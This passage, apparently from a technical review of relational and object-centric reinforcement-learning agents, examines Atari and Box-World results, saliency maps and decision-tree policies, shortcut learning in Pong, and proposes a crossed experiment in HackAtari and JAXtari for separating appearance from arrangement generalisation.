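SegDAC is harder to classify as relational. In the design that Brown and Berseth describe, its transformer uses a single query vector to collect information from all the object tokens. This attention weighs each object against the query but does not explicitly compare objects with each other the way self-attention does. SegDAC's gains are therefore weak evidence that modelling relations between objects helps generalisation, although the attention may still contribute to those gains.

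Yoon and colleagues come closest to measuring the relational part separately. They kept SLATE's slots but replaced the transformer with an MLP. The table shows the resulting success rates.

| Network after the slots | Object Goal | Object Interaction | Object Comparison | Property Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 98.5% | 78.7% | 97.9% | 98.0% |
| MLP | 90.0% | 3.0% | 23.8% | 22.9% |

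For reaching a fixed target, most of the benefit came from the slots. For pushing an object or finding the odd one out, the slots were of little use without the transformer. But relations may not explain all of that difference. The slots have no fixed order, which doesn't affect the transformer but means that the same object can appear at different positions in the MLP's input. A network that processed each slot separately and added up the results would avoid this problem without comparing objects.

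The scores in this table are also for colours the agents had trained on. They show that the transformer helped agents learn tasks about relations, but not whether it helped them maintain their performance when the colours changed.

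## Finding out which relation an agent relies on

Two relations can lead to the same action throughout training but to different actions once the game changes. How well a relational agent generalises therefore depends on which relation it learned to use, and researchers can't tell this from its training score. Zambaldi and colleagues count interpretability among the advantages of their design, because anyone can look up which objects the agent related to each other. If that works, researchers could spot a bad relation before the agent fails.

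### What the Box-World attention maps showed

Zambaldi and colleagues examined their Box-World agent's attention weights $w_{ij}$ for the cells that contained objects. For each object on the path to the gem, they drew arrows to the objects it attended to, with stronger arrows for larger weights. In one attention head, each key attended mostly to the locks it could open. In another, each key attended mostly to the agent's position, which may help the agent find its way around the room.

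The link between keys and locks remained in the test with arbitrary colour codes, in which a key no longer looks like its lock. In that test, the locks also attended to their keys, every object attended to the agent, and the agent and the gem attended to each other.

These patterns fit the agent having learned a general relation, unlocks(key, lock). Zambaldi and colleagues reasoned that such a relation should also work for unfamiliar combinations and longer paths, and the agent handled both. However, the attention maps don't establish that the agent's choices depended on this relation. A key that fits two locks attends to both, so the map doesn't show how the agent picks the box that leads to the gem.

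A large weight can also have a small effect, because the weight multiplies a value. Suppose a key has a weight of 0.9 on its lock and 0.1 on the agent, and one component of the value vector is 0.1 for the lock and 3 for the agent. The lock then adds 0.09 to that component of the output and the agent adds 0.3, although the map shows a bold arrow to the lock and a faint one to the agent. Either contribution may also have no effect on what later layers compute.

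A direct test would set the weight between a key and its lock to zero in a trained agent and check whether it stopped choosing the right box. Zambaldi and colleagues report no such test. Vijay and colleagues similarly deleted the edge between a ball and its bucket in their Sokoban variant, and the agent stopped pushing the ball towards the bucket. This is better evidence of cause than an attention map, though people had written that relation into the graph.

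### Saliency maps put to the test

Attention maps are one kind of saliency map, a picture of which parts of the input matter most to a network's output. Others are made by blurring or covering one region at a time and measuring how much the output changes, or by calculating how sensitive the output is to each pixel. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) collected 46 claims about game-playing agents from 11 papers that used such maps as evidence. Only three of the claims had any further experimental support, and none of the nine based on attention maps did.

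Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations of their own agents' behaviour, using versions of Breakout and Amidar whose game state they could edit. In Breakout, the saliency map was poor evidence that agents learn a general habit of aiming the ball through tunnels in the wall of bricks, as is popularly believed. The map highlighted a tunnel, but when they moved the bricks sideways, the highlighting weakened on the left and strengthened on the right, so it depended on where the tunnel was.

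In Amidar, the score display was often as salient as the player's character in the agent's saliency maps. Atrey and colleagues froze the displayed score, reset it, randomised it or made it count down. The agent's rewards changed, usually because it died earlier, but the maps stayed almost the same, so similar maps can accompany quite different behaviour.

The remaining test concerned a relation, the distance between the player and enemies. Enemies seemed to become more salient as they approached, which suggested that the agent had learned to monitor this distance. But measurements over 1,000 frames showed no consistent link between distance and salience, and moving the enemies closer or further away barely changed their salience. The agent may still have used the distance, but the saliency maps did not reliably show it.

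### Relations as propositions

A map highlights a pair of objects, but the viewer has to guess the relation between them. PrediNet, the module that Shanahan and colleagues tested on new shapes and colours, makes its comparisons more explicit because its output lists the objects' coordinates and the differences between the objects. A researcher can write each difference as a proposition, such as "relation 7 has the value 1.4 for the objects at (2, 3) and (9, 5)".

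In *Relational-grid-world*, Küçüksubaşı and Sürer (2021) trained a PrediNet agent on small Box-World levels and on their own game, in which the agent needs to collect a sword before it meets an enemy. They report extracting the agent's relations as propositions, and argue that this makes its "statistical policy logic" easier to follow. However, they give no examples of the propositions and leave processing them with logic to future work.

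Küçüksubaşı and Sürer's agent has four heads and 32 relations, so it computes 128 values for every screen. The relations have no names, so someone would have to work out what each one measures. Küçüksubaşı and Sürer hope that later versions will learn relations that correspond to size, colour or location. Further layers then turn the values into an action, so a list of relations would not be enough to explain how the agent chooses what to do.

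Their comparison agent, which used self-attention, learned Box-World somewhat better overall, but its attention map highlighted empty squares around the key and the agent because each convolutional filter covered more than one square. Küçüksubaşı and Sürer expected this to disappear with more training, but it shows that a highlighted square need not contain the object that matters.

They motivate the work by observing that neural agents may fail in a similar environment that looks different. However, their experiments measure how well agents learn, not how well they cope with a new appearance.

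### SCoBots and their decision trees

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, avoided the naming problem by choosing the relations themselves. Their agents, called SCoBots, choose an action in three steps:

1. An object extractor lists each object's class, position, size, colour and orientation.
2. Fixed functions calculate relations and other quantities from the list, such as the horizontal distance between two objects or the speed of one.
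3. A decision tree compares these numbers with thresholds, one at a time, until it reaches an action.

A small neural network first learns to play from rewards, and an algorithm called VIPER then trains the tree to imitate it. The tree then plays the game in place of the network, so its branches are the actual policy and can be read directly. In Skiing, for instance, one branch steers right when the horizontal distance from the player to the left-hand flag is more than 15 pixels.

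The relations matter a lot to a tree because it tests one number at a time. A tree that receives only the heights of the ball and paddle needs different thresholds for different paddle positions to decide whether the ball is above the paddle, while a tree that receives the difference between the heights only needs to test whether it is above zero. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the relation functions, the tree agents did worse in six of nine Atari games. Neural networks with the same object lists did significantly worse in only one, Seaquest, presumably because they could compute the relations themselves. So in most of these games, built-in relations made the policy readable but did not make a neural agent more skilful.

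Making the agents readable lowered their scores only slightly. Delfosse and colleagues report that SCoBots did at least as well as pixel agents in all nine games, although their table shows the final, human-guided version scoring 69 points in Boxing and the pixel agent 90. The SCoBots received information about objects from the game's memory. When simulated errors removed 5 per cent of the objects and shifted the others by a few pixels, the neural versions still learned comparable policies in every game except Kangaroo.

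People can also edit the concepts by removing an object, property or relation before training, or by using a relation to define an extra reward. In Kangaroo, agents earned points by punching monkeys and never reached the captive joey at the top of the screen. Delfosse and colleagues added a reward based on the distance to the joey, and agents trained with it completed the level. The new reward corrected the agents' goal rather than their perception, but it was easy to write because the distance was already one of their inputs.

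### The shortcut in Pong

Delfosse and colleagues unexpectedly found that the tree for Pong selected moves by comparing the height of the agent's paddle with that of the opponent's, and made little use of the ball's position. The opponent's paddle follows the ball with only a short delay, so the heights of that paddle and the ball have a correlation above 99 per cent. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the opponent's paddle the more reliable guide.

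The example below shows why training does little to correct this. Heights are in pixel rows counted from the top of the screen.

| Situation | Ball | Opponent | Agent's paddle | Follow the ball | Follow the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary play | 60 | 62 | 80 | Up | Up |
| Ordinary play | 100 | 98 | 80 | Down | Down |
| Opponent frozen | 60 | 110 | 80 | Up | Down |

In ordinary play, the two rules disagree only when the agent's paddle is at a height between those of the ball and the opponent. Those two heights are nearly equal, so the paddle is then already close enough to hit the ball, and both rules earn the same reward. Both rules also compare two objects. A relational inductive bias favours policies that use relations, but it does not favour a relation to the ball over a relation to the opponent.

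Saliency maps did not reveal that the pixel agents used the opponent as a shortcut. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, which are the objects a sensible Pong player would watch. When Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible but left it playing, both the pixel agents and the unedited SCoBots dropped to the level of random play. SCoBots trained without the opponent in their list of objects could play both versions, and they did about as well in the ordinary game as the unedited SCoBots, scoring 17.5 compared with 17.2.

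Another test uses HackAtari's version of Pong in which the opponent freezes while the ball is approaching the agent. The program reads the ball's horizontal speed from memory to detect the approach, then keeps resetting the opponent's height to its previous value. The ball and both paddles remain visible, but the frozen opponent no longer tracks the ball. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) tested their input formats this way in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*. Scores run from −21 to 21.

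| Input | Original | Opponent frozen | Opponent invisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 21 | −4.4 | – |
| Object masks | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Binary masks | 21 | 11.3 | 21 |
| Class masks | 21 | 8.3 | 21 |
| Planes | 21 | 12.4 | 21 |
| List of object properties | 21 | −21 | −20.9 |

All six agents played the original game perfectly, but the agent with the object list lost every point when the opponent was frozen. Blüml and colleagues cite earlier results in which pixel agents learned the altered versions just as well as the original, so extra difficulty doesn't explain the losses.

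The object list contained the ball's correct position throughout, so the extractor did not cause the failure. The list also gave the opponent's position in the same format, and a fully connected network can compute the height difference between the two paddles as easily as the difference between the agent's paddle and the ball. Clean objects make every relation between them easier to learn, including the wrong ones. Drawing on other research on shortcuts, Blüml and colleagues add that networks tend to use whichever cue is simplest to extract, even when another is more informative.

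Blüml and colleagues suggest that the masks helped because of locality: a convolutional network combines neighbouring pixels before distant ones. The ball is next to the agent's paddle when the agent hits it, whereas the opponent is always on the far side of the screen. Locality can't be the whole explanation, because the pixel agent's convolutional network had it too. They credit the combination of masks and locality, but they did not test the two separately. One test would be to give the masks to a fully connected network, which lacks locality. If its score also collapsed when the opponent froze, that would support their explanation.

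The results for binary masks, class masks and planes are also less clear than their averages suggest. Each format had only three trained agents, and the uncertainty range for binary masks runs from −2 to 20. These agents played perfectly without a visible opponent but lost points when a frozen one was visible. Perhaps they could play using only the ball, but the opponent's position misled them when they could see it.

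Not every pixel agent learns the shortcut. In the study of relative coordinates by Derstroff and colleagues, hiding the opponent did not harm the pixel agent, but it ruined the performance of a transformer given screen coordinates, even though the transformer's self-attention compared every pair of objects. A relational module evidently does not prevent an agent from learning the wrong relation.

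### Rule changes in other games

Freezing the opponent changes the game's rules, and object-centric agents did poorly under many other rule changes. In their comparison with human players, Blüml and colleagues tested several of these agents on the same 15 variations as the pixel agents. Most gameplay changes greatly reduced the performance of every type of object-centric agent they tested.

SCoBots did best, losing less than 30 per cent of their performance in 9 of the 15 games. Those nine probably include the colour changes, which barely affected any agent with extracted objects, so the figure overstates how well SCoBots coped with new rules. Human guidance may also have helped. In the 2024 experiments, people removed concepts they considered unimportant before the guided SCoBots began training, and an agent can't learn to use a misleading cue that it never receives.

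An agent's performance can drop sharply under new rules even if it did not learn a shortcut. In Freeway, a car ten pixels to the left of the chicken is dangerous if it is driving right at its usual speed, but harmless if it has stopped. The same distance then calls for a different response, so an agent that learned sound rules for moving traffic may fail when the cars stop. Blüml and colleagues found that the performance of mask agents also dropped sharply when the cars behaved differently, and concluded that the agents' policies depended on predictable motion.

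Extracting objects can even make an agent more fragile. In a variation of River Raid with a straight river, the pixel agent's score fell from 7,849 to 6,689, so it kept 85 per cent. Agents with object masks, binary masks, class masks or planes all scored around 8,000 in the original game but kept only 33 to 37 per cent. The masks blacked out the river, which had protected these agents when its colour changed. But this also hid the aircraft's distance from the banks, a relation the agents needed when the river's shape changed. They may have managed in the original game by learning where the banks usually were.

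### Attention over the course of training

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried to make saliency more reliable by measuring it repeatedly and checking it against behaviour. Instead of judging a few maps by eye, they added up the saliency of all the pixels that belong to each object:

$$h(o)=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\sum_{k\in S}R_k(x)\,R^{(k)}_o(x)$$

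Here $X$ is a set of 50 screens, and $S$ contains the units in the last hidden layer that account for 90 per cent of the output. $R_k(x)$ measures how much unit $k$ contributes to the output for screen $x$, and $R^{(k)}_o(x)$ measures how much the pixels of object $o$ contribute to that unit. Because the screens stay the same throughout training, any change in $h$ must come from changes in the network.

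Beylier and colleagues compared four learning algorithms using identical networks: DQN and QR-DQN, which estimate action values, and A2C and PPO, which adjust the policy directly. In Breakout, all four soon shifted their attention from the bricks and the score display to the ball and the paddle, before their scores had noticeably improved. DQN and QR-DQN later returned to the bricks, which eventually received about 60 per cent of their attention, compared with about 20 per cent for A2C and PPO.

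This difference in attention to the bricks matched a difference in robustness. When Beylier and colleagues recoloured the bricks, DQN and QR-DQN lost nearly all of their score, while A2C and PPO lost almost nothing. Recolouring the score display and the wall above the bricks, an area of similar size that got little attention, had no measurable effect on any of the agents. The difference in attention also appeared with three other ways of calculating saliency. QR-DQN had scored about as well as A2C and PPO in the original game, so its training score did not indicate that it would fail when the bricks were recoloured.

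The pattern may not hold for every DQN agent. In tests by Blüml and colleagues, red bricks hurt i-DQN but not DQN. The agents were trained differently and the bricks had different colours, so the results don't directly contradict each other. But they make it risky to predict an agent's robustness from the name of its algorithm instead of measuring it.

Beylier and colleagues also built versions of Pong with two balls. In one version, the second ball earned no reward, but agents still attended to it. When an agent could reach only one ball, it most often chose the one it had attended to more, and swapping the balls' colours did not change its preference.

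Their method measures attention to objects, and they acknowledge that it may miss relations such as distances, which are harder to label. An agent that attends to the ball and both paddles in Pong could be comparing its own paddle with the ball or with the opponent's paddle, and attention totals for each object would not show which.

### Which readings predicted transfer

The decision tree in Pong produced the most successful predictions. It implied that the agent would fail if the opponent was not visible, and that an agent whose inputs left out the opponent would play normally. Both predictions were correct. Attention to the bricks in Breakout also predicted which agents would fail after a recolouring, though the evidence covers only four algorithms in one game.

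Ordinary saliency maps were falsely reassuring in Pong, and in Amidar they barely changed when the agent's performance changed. The Box-World maps were consistent with the agent's success on new combinations of keys and locks, but nobody showed that the highlighted relation caused that success. Küçüksubaşı and Sürer did not use PrediNet's propositions to predict how their agent would respond to a change.

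The two successful readings predicted different kinds of failure. Knowing that an agent depended on the bricks was enough to predict the effect of repainting them. Freezing the opponent in Pong didn't change how any object looked, so predicting that failure required knowing which two objects the agent compared.

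## How to run an experiment that separates the two kinds of generalisation

Many of the comparisons so far change the policy and the source of objects together, or colours and layout together. A crossed design separates these factors by pairing each type of policy with each source of objects, then testing every pair on a change of appearance, a change of layout, and both.

### Six agents and four versions of the game

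The two policies should differ only in whether they compare objects. One suitable pair is

$$\text{relational: } f\Big(\sum_{i,j}g(o_i,o_j)\Big)\qquad\qquad \text{non-relational: } f\Big(\sum_i h(o_i)\Big)$$

where $o_i$ is the description of object $i$, and $f$, $g$ and $h$ are small learned networks. The relational policy is a relation network. Its rival passes each object through $h$ alone and adds up the results, so it also accepts objects in any order and number. An MLP that reads objects from fixed places in a list would be a worse rival, because a mere change in their order could make it fail. Both policies need the player and any goal among their objects, and both need the same normalisation, since their sums grow with the number of objects. The rival's final network can still work out some relations from the total, but the architecture gives it no help.

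Matching the number of parameters takes some adjustment, because $g$ receives two objects and $h$ only one. If ten numbers describe each object, a first layer of 128 units has 20 × 128 + 128 = 2,688 parameters in $g$ and 1,408 in $h$. Widening the layer in $h$ to 244 units brings it to 2,684. The wider layer also adds parameters to the next one, so the total counts should match. Networks of equal size still differ in computation, since ten objects require a hundred uses of $g$ and ten of $h$, so training time is worth reporting too.

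Each policy then receives objects from three sources:

- **Convolutional features.** Each cell of a convolutional network's output counts as an object and carries its coordinates. The network learns from reward along with the policy.
- **A learned extractor.** A detector lists the position, size and type of each object. Researchers train it beforehand on labelled frames and then freeze it.
- **True objects.** The simulator supplies the same list without errors.

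All three sources should use screen coordinates. Player-relative coordinates would give the non-relational policy a relation it is supposed to lack, and they improved even an MLP in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*.

The six agents play the original game, a version with new colours, a version with a new arrangement, and a version with both changes, which makes 24 scores per game. The combined version shows whether one change increases the loss caused by the other. If an agent keeps 40 per cent of its score when the colours change and 85 per cent when the arrangement changes, it would keep 34 per cent (0.40 × 0.85) when both change, provided the two losses are independent. A much lower result would suggest, for example, that the agent recognises a red ball only in familiar places.

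### The steps in order

1. Define one appearance change and one arrangement change. Each should affect objects that a trained agent has to use.
2. Train fresh agents on each changed version to confirm that they can learn it.
3. Choose the test colours and keep them out of all other training, including the extractor's.
4. Train the extractor, measure its accuracy in the original and the new colours, and freeze it.
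5. Train the six agents on the original game for the same number of steps, with at least ten runs each.
6. Test every run on all four versions with its weights frozen.
7. Replace the extractor with one that also handles the new colours, leave the policy frozen, and repeat the tests.
8. Train both image-based policies again with augmentation, and test them in the same way.

### What the controls rule out

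Training agents on the changed version shows whether it is harder than the original, as it did for HackAtari's versions of Freeway and Kangaroo. Each of the six agents needs its own check, because black cars on a black road may be invisible to an agent given pixels but clear to one given a list of true positions.

The experiment should measure the extractor's accuracy on the same game states drawn in both sets of colours. Measuring it during play would mix the effect of colour with that of the agent's mistakes, since an agent that loses early reaches different screens. Accuracy for each type of object is more useful than an average, because an extractor that always misses the ball can still find 90 per cent of the objects in a scene with ten.

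Replacing the extractor while keeping the policy frozen shows which of the two caused a failure. Suppose the original extractor misses a red ball, and the replacement detects it and correctly labels it as red. If the policy recovers its score, the fault was in the extractor. If it still fails, the policy can't use an accurate description that contains an unfamiliar colour, as happened to the agent given true object states in the experiments by Yoon and colleagues. Both extractors must use the same fixed output format, such as coordinates and named properties. Learned slots don't have a fixed format, because each slot network learns its own encoding during training, and a policy trained on one encoding can't use another.

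Withholding whole colours tests the agent on colours it has never seen, whereas Box-World withholds only pairs of familiar colours. Researchers might choose ten colours, train on seven, and keep the other three off every object, background and distractor during training. Training on several colours also gives the agent some evidence that colour is irrelevant. If the agent trains on a single colour scheme, any robustness must come from its design.

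Greyscale preprocessing can undo this precaution. The usual conversion is

$$\text{grey}=0.299\,R+0.587\,G+0.114\,B$$

Pure red (255, 0, 0) and a strong blue (0, 80, 255) both have a value of 76 after standard greyscale conversion. If red is a training colour and this blue is a test colour, the test doesn't measure generalisation to a new colour, because the agent receives the same grey for both.

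If the two policies perform equally well on new colours with augmentation, the relational module isn't needed to generalise to new colours. Random recolouring will sometimes produce a shade close to a withheld one, so the test colours are less new to the augmented agents. Their scores should therefore go in a separate row alongside the other agents' scores.

### A worked example

The scores below are invented. Random play scores zero, which is also the lowest possible score. The true-object list leaves out colour.

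| Object source | Policy | Original | Recoloured | Rearranged | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional features | Relational | 100 | 40 | 85 | 34 |
| | Non-relational | 95 | 38 | 45 | 18 |
| Learned extractor | Relational | 98 | 70 | 83 | 59 |
| | Non-relational | 94 | 67 | 44 | 31 |
| True objects | Relational | 100 | 100 | 86 | 86 |
| | Non-relational | 96 | 96 | 45 | 45 |

With convolutional features, both agents keep 40 per cent of their original score after the recolouring. The relational agent still scores slightly higher, 40 against 38, because it started slightly higher. After the rearrangement, the relational agent keeps 85 per cent of its original score and the other agent keeps 47 per cent. Relations therefore helped with the new arrangement but not with the new colours.

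A single number can express this difference. Writing $\varrho$ for retained performance,

$$\Delta=\big(\varrho^{\text{rel}}_{\text{arrangement}}-\varrho^{\text{non}}_{\text{arrangement}}\big)-\big(\varrho^{\text{rel}}_{\text{appearance}}-\varrho^{\text{non}}_{\text{appearance}}\big)$$

Here $\Delta$ is (85 − 47) − (40 − 40), or 38 percentage points. The opposite conclusion would need scores of something like 100, 85 and 47 for the relational agent, with its rival's scores unchanged. The relational agent would then keep 85 per cent when the environment is recoloured, against its rival's 40 per cent. Both would keep 47 per cent when it is rearranged, so $\Delta$ would be −45 percentage points. A value near zero is ambiguous, because relations might help equally with both changes or with neither, so the two differences in brackets should be reported alongside $\Delta$.

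With true objects, neither policy loses anything to the recolouring, so the loss with pixels occurred between the screen and the object list. The learned extractor prevents part of that loss, since both policies keep 71 per cent. The gap between the policies after rearrangement is almost the same with all three sources, as it should be if comparing objects has a real benefit.

Different scores in the bottom rows would change the interpretation. If the non-relational policy also kept 85 per cent after rearrangement when given true objects, its difficulty with pixels would have come from extracting positions from the convolutional features. If the true-object list included colour and both policies still dropped to 40 per cent, the problem would be how the policies handle the new colour, and a better extractor would not help.

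### Runs, averages and intervals

Training the same agent twice can give very different results, so each training run counts as one data point. Running more test episodes makes the score for one trained agent more precise, but gives no information about how another training run would turn out.

A single run can reverse the ranking of two agents by mean score. In Kangaroo, the transformer with screen coordinates had a mean score of 4,946, and ORBiT, the same network with relative coordinates, had 3,526. But one run of the screen-coordinate agent reached 12,680. ORBiT was slightly ahead on the interquartile mean, with 3,727 against 3,435.

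A bootstrap confidence interval shows how much such accidents matter. From ten runs, a program draws ten at random, allowing repeats, and calculates the interquartile mean of that sample. It does this thousands of times, and the interval is the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the results. When the data cover several games, the program draws separately within each game so that every sample includes all of them. Three runs, as in the tests by Blüml and colleagues, allow only 10 different samples, while five allow 126 and ten allow 92,378.

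In the crossed design, each run plays all four versions, so retained performance can be calculated for each run. The relevant intervals are those around $\Delta$ and its two gaps, because separate intervals for the two policies may overlap even when the difference between them is clear.

The experiment needs a rule, fixed in advance, for handling runs that never learned the original game. The transformer with screen coordinates scored −11 in Boxing both before and after the boxers switched positions, so its retained performance is 100 per cent even though it never learned to play well.

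### Where zero is

*Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* measures retained performance from the lowest score the game allows:

$$\varrho=\frac{r_{\text{var}}-r_{\min}}{r_{\text{org}}-r_{\min}}$$

Here $r_{\text{org}}$ and $r_{\text{var}}$ are the scores in the original game and the variation. Blüml and colleagues instead subtract the score of random play, measured separately in each version. Their performance change, plus one, gives the retained share:

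$$1+PC=\frac{S_{\text{mod}}-R_{\text{mod}}}{S_{\text{org}}-R_{\text{org}}}$$

where $S$ is the agent's score and $R$ that of random play. (The formula assumes that the agent beats random play in the original.)

Suppose an agent scores 1,000 in the original environment and 300 in the variation. Measured from a minimum score of zero, it has kept 30 per cent of its performance. If random play scores 200 in both versions, the agent has kept 100 of its 800 points above random, or 12.5 per cent.

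The difference can be much larger in games with negative scores. When Blüml and colleagues recoloured the player in Boxing, PPO's score fell from 99 to −1. The agent kept about 50 per cent of its performance measured from the lowest possible score, −100, but none measured from random play, which scores about zero. The second figure is closer to what happened, since the agent no longer outboxed its opponent, so random play is the better baseline for measuring retained skill. Papers should also report the raw scores and both baselines so that readers can recalculate.

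### Why pixel agents lose 7 per cent in one study and most of their score in another

The pixel agent in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* lost 7 per cent of its performance on HackAtari's modified games. In earlier tests by Blüml and colleagues, IMPALA, their most robust pixel agent, lost more than half its score in 10 of 15 games.

The choice of zero point explains little of this drop. When the scores reported by Blüml and colleagues are measured from the lowest possible score, PPO still loses about 80 per cent, on an interquartile mean across the 15 variations that people also played.

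The choice of variations matters far more. Blüml and colleagues picked those 15 partly because most agents did worse on them. That suits their aim of finding changes that people handle and agents don't, but it makes the failure rate a poor estimate for changes in general. The ten variations in the later study include a hidden opponent in Pong, gravity in Breakout and a missing shield in Space Invaders, but no plain recolourings. The later study therefore leaves out the red boxer, the red paddle and ball, and the new River Raid colours, which were among the changes that harmed pixel agents' performance most.

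Four variations appear in both studies. The table compares the PPO pixel agents, with zero at the lowest possible score.

| Variation | Blüml and colleagues | Kept | *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar: enemies become pigs | 1,052 → 1,313 | 125% | 578 → 591 | 102% |
| Boxing: boxers switch positions | 99 → 57 | 79% | 92 → 91 | 99% |
| Frostbite: ice floes repositioned | 301 → 9 | 3% | 285 → 46 | 16% |
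| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 7,225 → 326 | 5% | 3,907 → 466 | 12% |

The studies largely agree on these four. Both agents cope with the pigs, and both collapse in Frostbite and Ms. Pac-Man. The simple averages of the retained shares are 53 and 57 per cent.

An agent that collapses in two of ten games can still show a loss of only 7 per cent, because the interquartile mean excludes the lowest results. On a plain average across the ten games, the agent retains 82 per cent of its score, a loss of 18 per cent. Excluding the two highest and two lowest results raises the average to 95 per cent, and the two lowest are the collapses, in Frostbite and Ms. Pac-Man. (The published loss of 7 per cent is calculated from individual episodes, so it differs slightly.) It is safer to take the interquartile mean across runs, within one game and one change, and to list the changes separately.

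Training length may account for some of the remaining difference. Blüml and colleagues trained their PPO agents on five times as many frames, and longer training could make an agent more specialised. That might explain the gap in Boxing, but neither study tested the same agent at both lengths.

The 7 per cent figure describes typical performance under ten changes that mostly affected rules and layout, so it isn't evidence that pixel agents tolerate new colours.

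### JAXtari

HackAtari can edit a game's memory but can't change its program. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) reimplements 45 Atari games in JAX, a Python library for fast numerical computing on graphics processors, so researchers can change the rules as well as the memory. For instance, they can move the ladders in Kangaroo, which HackAtari can't do because the game doesn't store the ladders' positions in memory.

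Each JAXtari game stores its state as a set of named values, such as the ball's position and speed. Separate parts of the program use these values to list the objects on the screen and to draw the picture. An agent can receive the object list, the picture or both. In the crossed experiment, the pixels and true objects therefore describe exactly the same moment, and a researcher can check an extractor by drawing one saved state in two colour schemes. JAXtari doesn't include a learned extractor, but it can produce labelled frames for training one.

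Modifications can replace a sprite, change a constant such as an object's speed, or rewrite a rule, and researchers can combine them. The table groups some existing modifications into these three types.

| Change | Pong | Freeway | Kangaroo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Player's paddle turns red | All cars turn black | Ladders become ropes |
| Arrangement | Player's paddle moves sideways | Cars start in the centre of the screen | Ladders switch sides |
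| Rules | Opponent waits until the player hits the ball | Cars stop at random | Punching monkeys costs points |

The Kangaroo column needs careful interpretation because agents find the same shortcuts in JAXtari's version of the game as in the original. An agent that stays at the bottom punching monkeys would keep its score whatever happened to the ladders.

Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO on 15 of the games for 10 million steps with three seeds, then tested the agents on modified versions without further training. Scores fell under most modifications, including some that made the games easier. On several games, the pixel agents failed when only the sprites changed and the gameplay stayed the same. They also report that the absolute size of the change stayed well above zero, and interpret this as a sign of consistent collapse. The signed changes are better evidence, because a mixture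 of gains and losses, or chance variation, would also push the absolute size above zero.

The study compares a convolutional network given pixels with a fully connected network given object lists. Delfosse and colleagues gave the fully connected network's first layer 461 units to match the convolutional layers' parameter count. They did not train a relational policy, so the crossed experiment remains to be done in JAXtari.

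The experiment is feasible because thousands of games can run in parallel on one processor. Run this way, 100 million steps took an average of 32 minutes from pixels and 8 minutes from object lists. At those rates, ten runs of each of the six agents would take about 24 hours per game, counting the extractor-based agents as pixel agents. A relational policy would be slower because it compares every pair of objects. By comparison, *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* reports over four hours for a run of 10 million steps on an older processor, which would come to about 255 hours for sixty runs.

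The new games closely copy the originals, but timing, collisions and random events may differ slightly. To limit these differences, Delfosse and colleagues had one language model compile each game's rules from the manuals and another check the code against them. People then played the two versions side by side. In Frostbite, for example, the check flagged that reversing an ice floe carries no penalty once the igloo is complete, and a human tester confirmed that the original works the same way. Pixel agents learn at a similar pace in both versions and reach scores of the same order of magnitude. Even so, Delfosse and colleagues don't expect a policy trained on one version to work directly on the other, so existing Atari agents would need retraining.

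Differences in settings also affect comparisons with older results. JAXtari's tests did not randomly repeat actions, whereas Blüml and colleagues randomly repeated a quarter of them. JAXtari also doesn't distribute Atari's artwork, so users without a licence can play with plain coloured rectangles. Two laboratories could therefore train on the same game with different pictures, so they should state which sprites they used.

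Delfosse and colleagues warn that some modifications change the goal, the difficulty or the best strategy, which makes a drop in score hard to interpret. They advise reporting visual changes, dynamics changes, reward changes, simplifications and harder variants separately. These categories overlap, because the first three describe what changed and the last two describe difficulty. An experiment on relations also needs a category for changes to how objects are arranged. Giving each modification two labels would be clearer, one for what changed and one for difficulty, measured by how well agents score when they train on it.

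A modification's name can be misleading. Replacing the coconuts in Kangaroo with fireballs, one of the paper's examples, changes the object's width and height as well as its appearance, and so may change what counts as a hit. Another modification swaps the colours of enemies and collectable items in Q\*bert. The rules and positions stay the same, but a player who had learned to recognise enemies by colour would run towards them. Failing that test shows that the agent uses colour, which may have been sensible in the original game. A colour that never appeared in training is a fairer test of whether the agent can cope with a new look.
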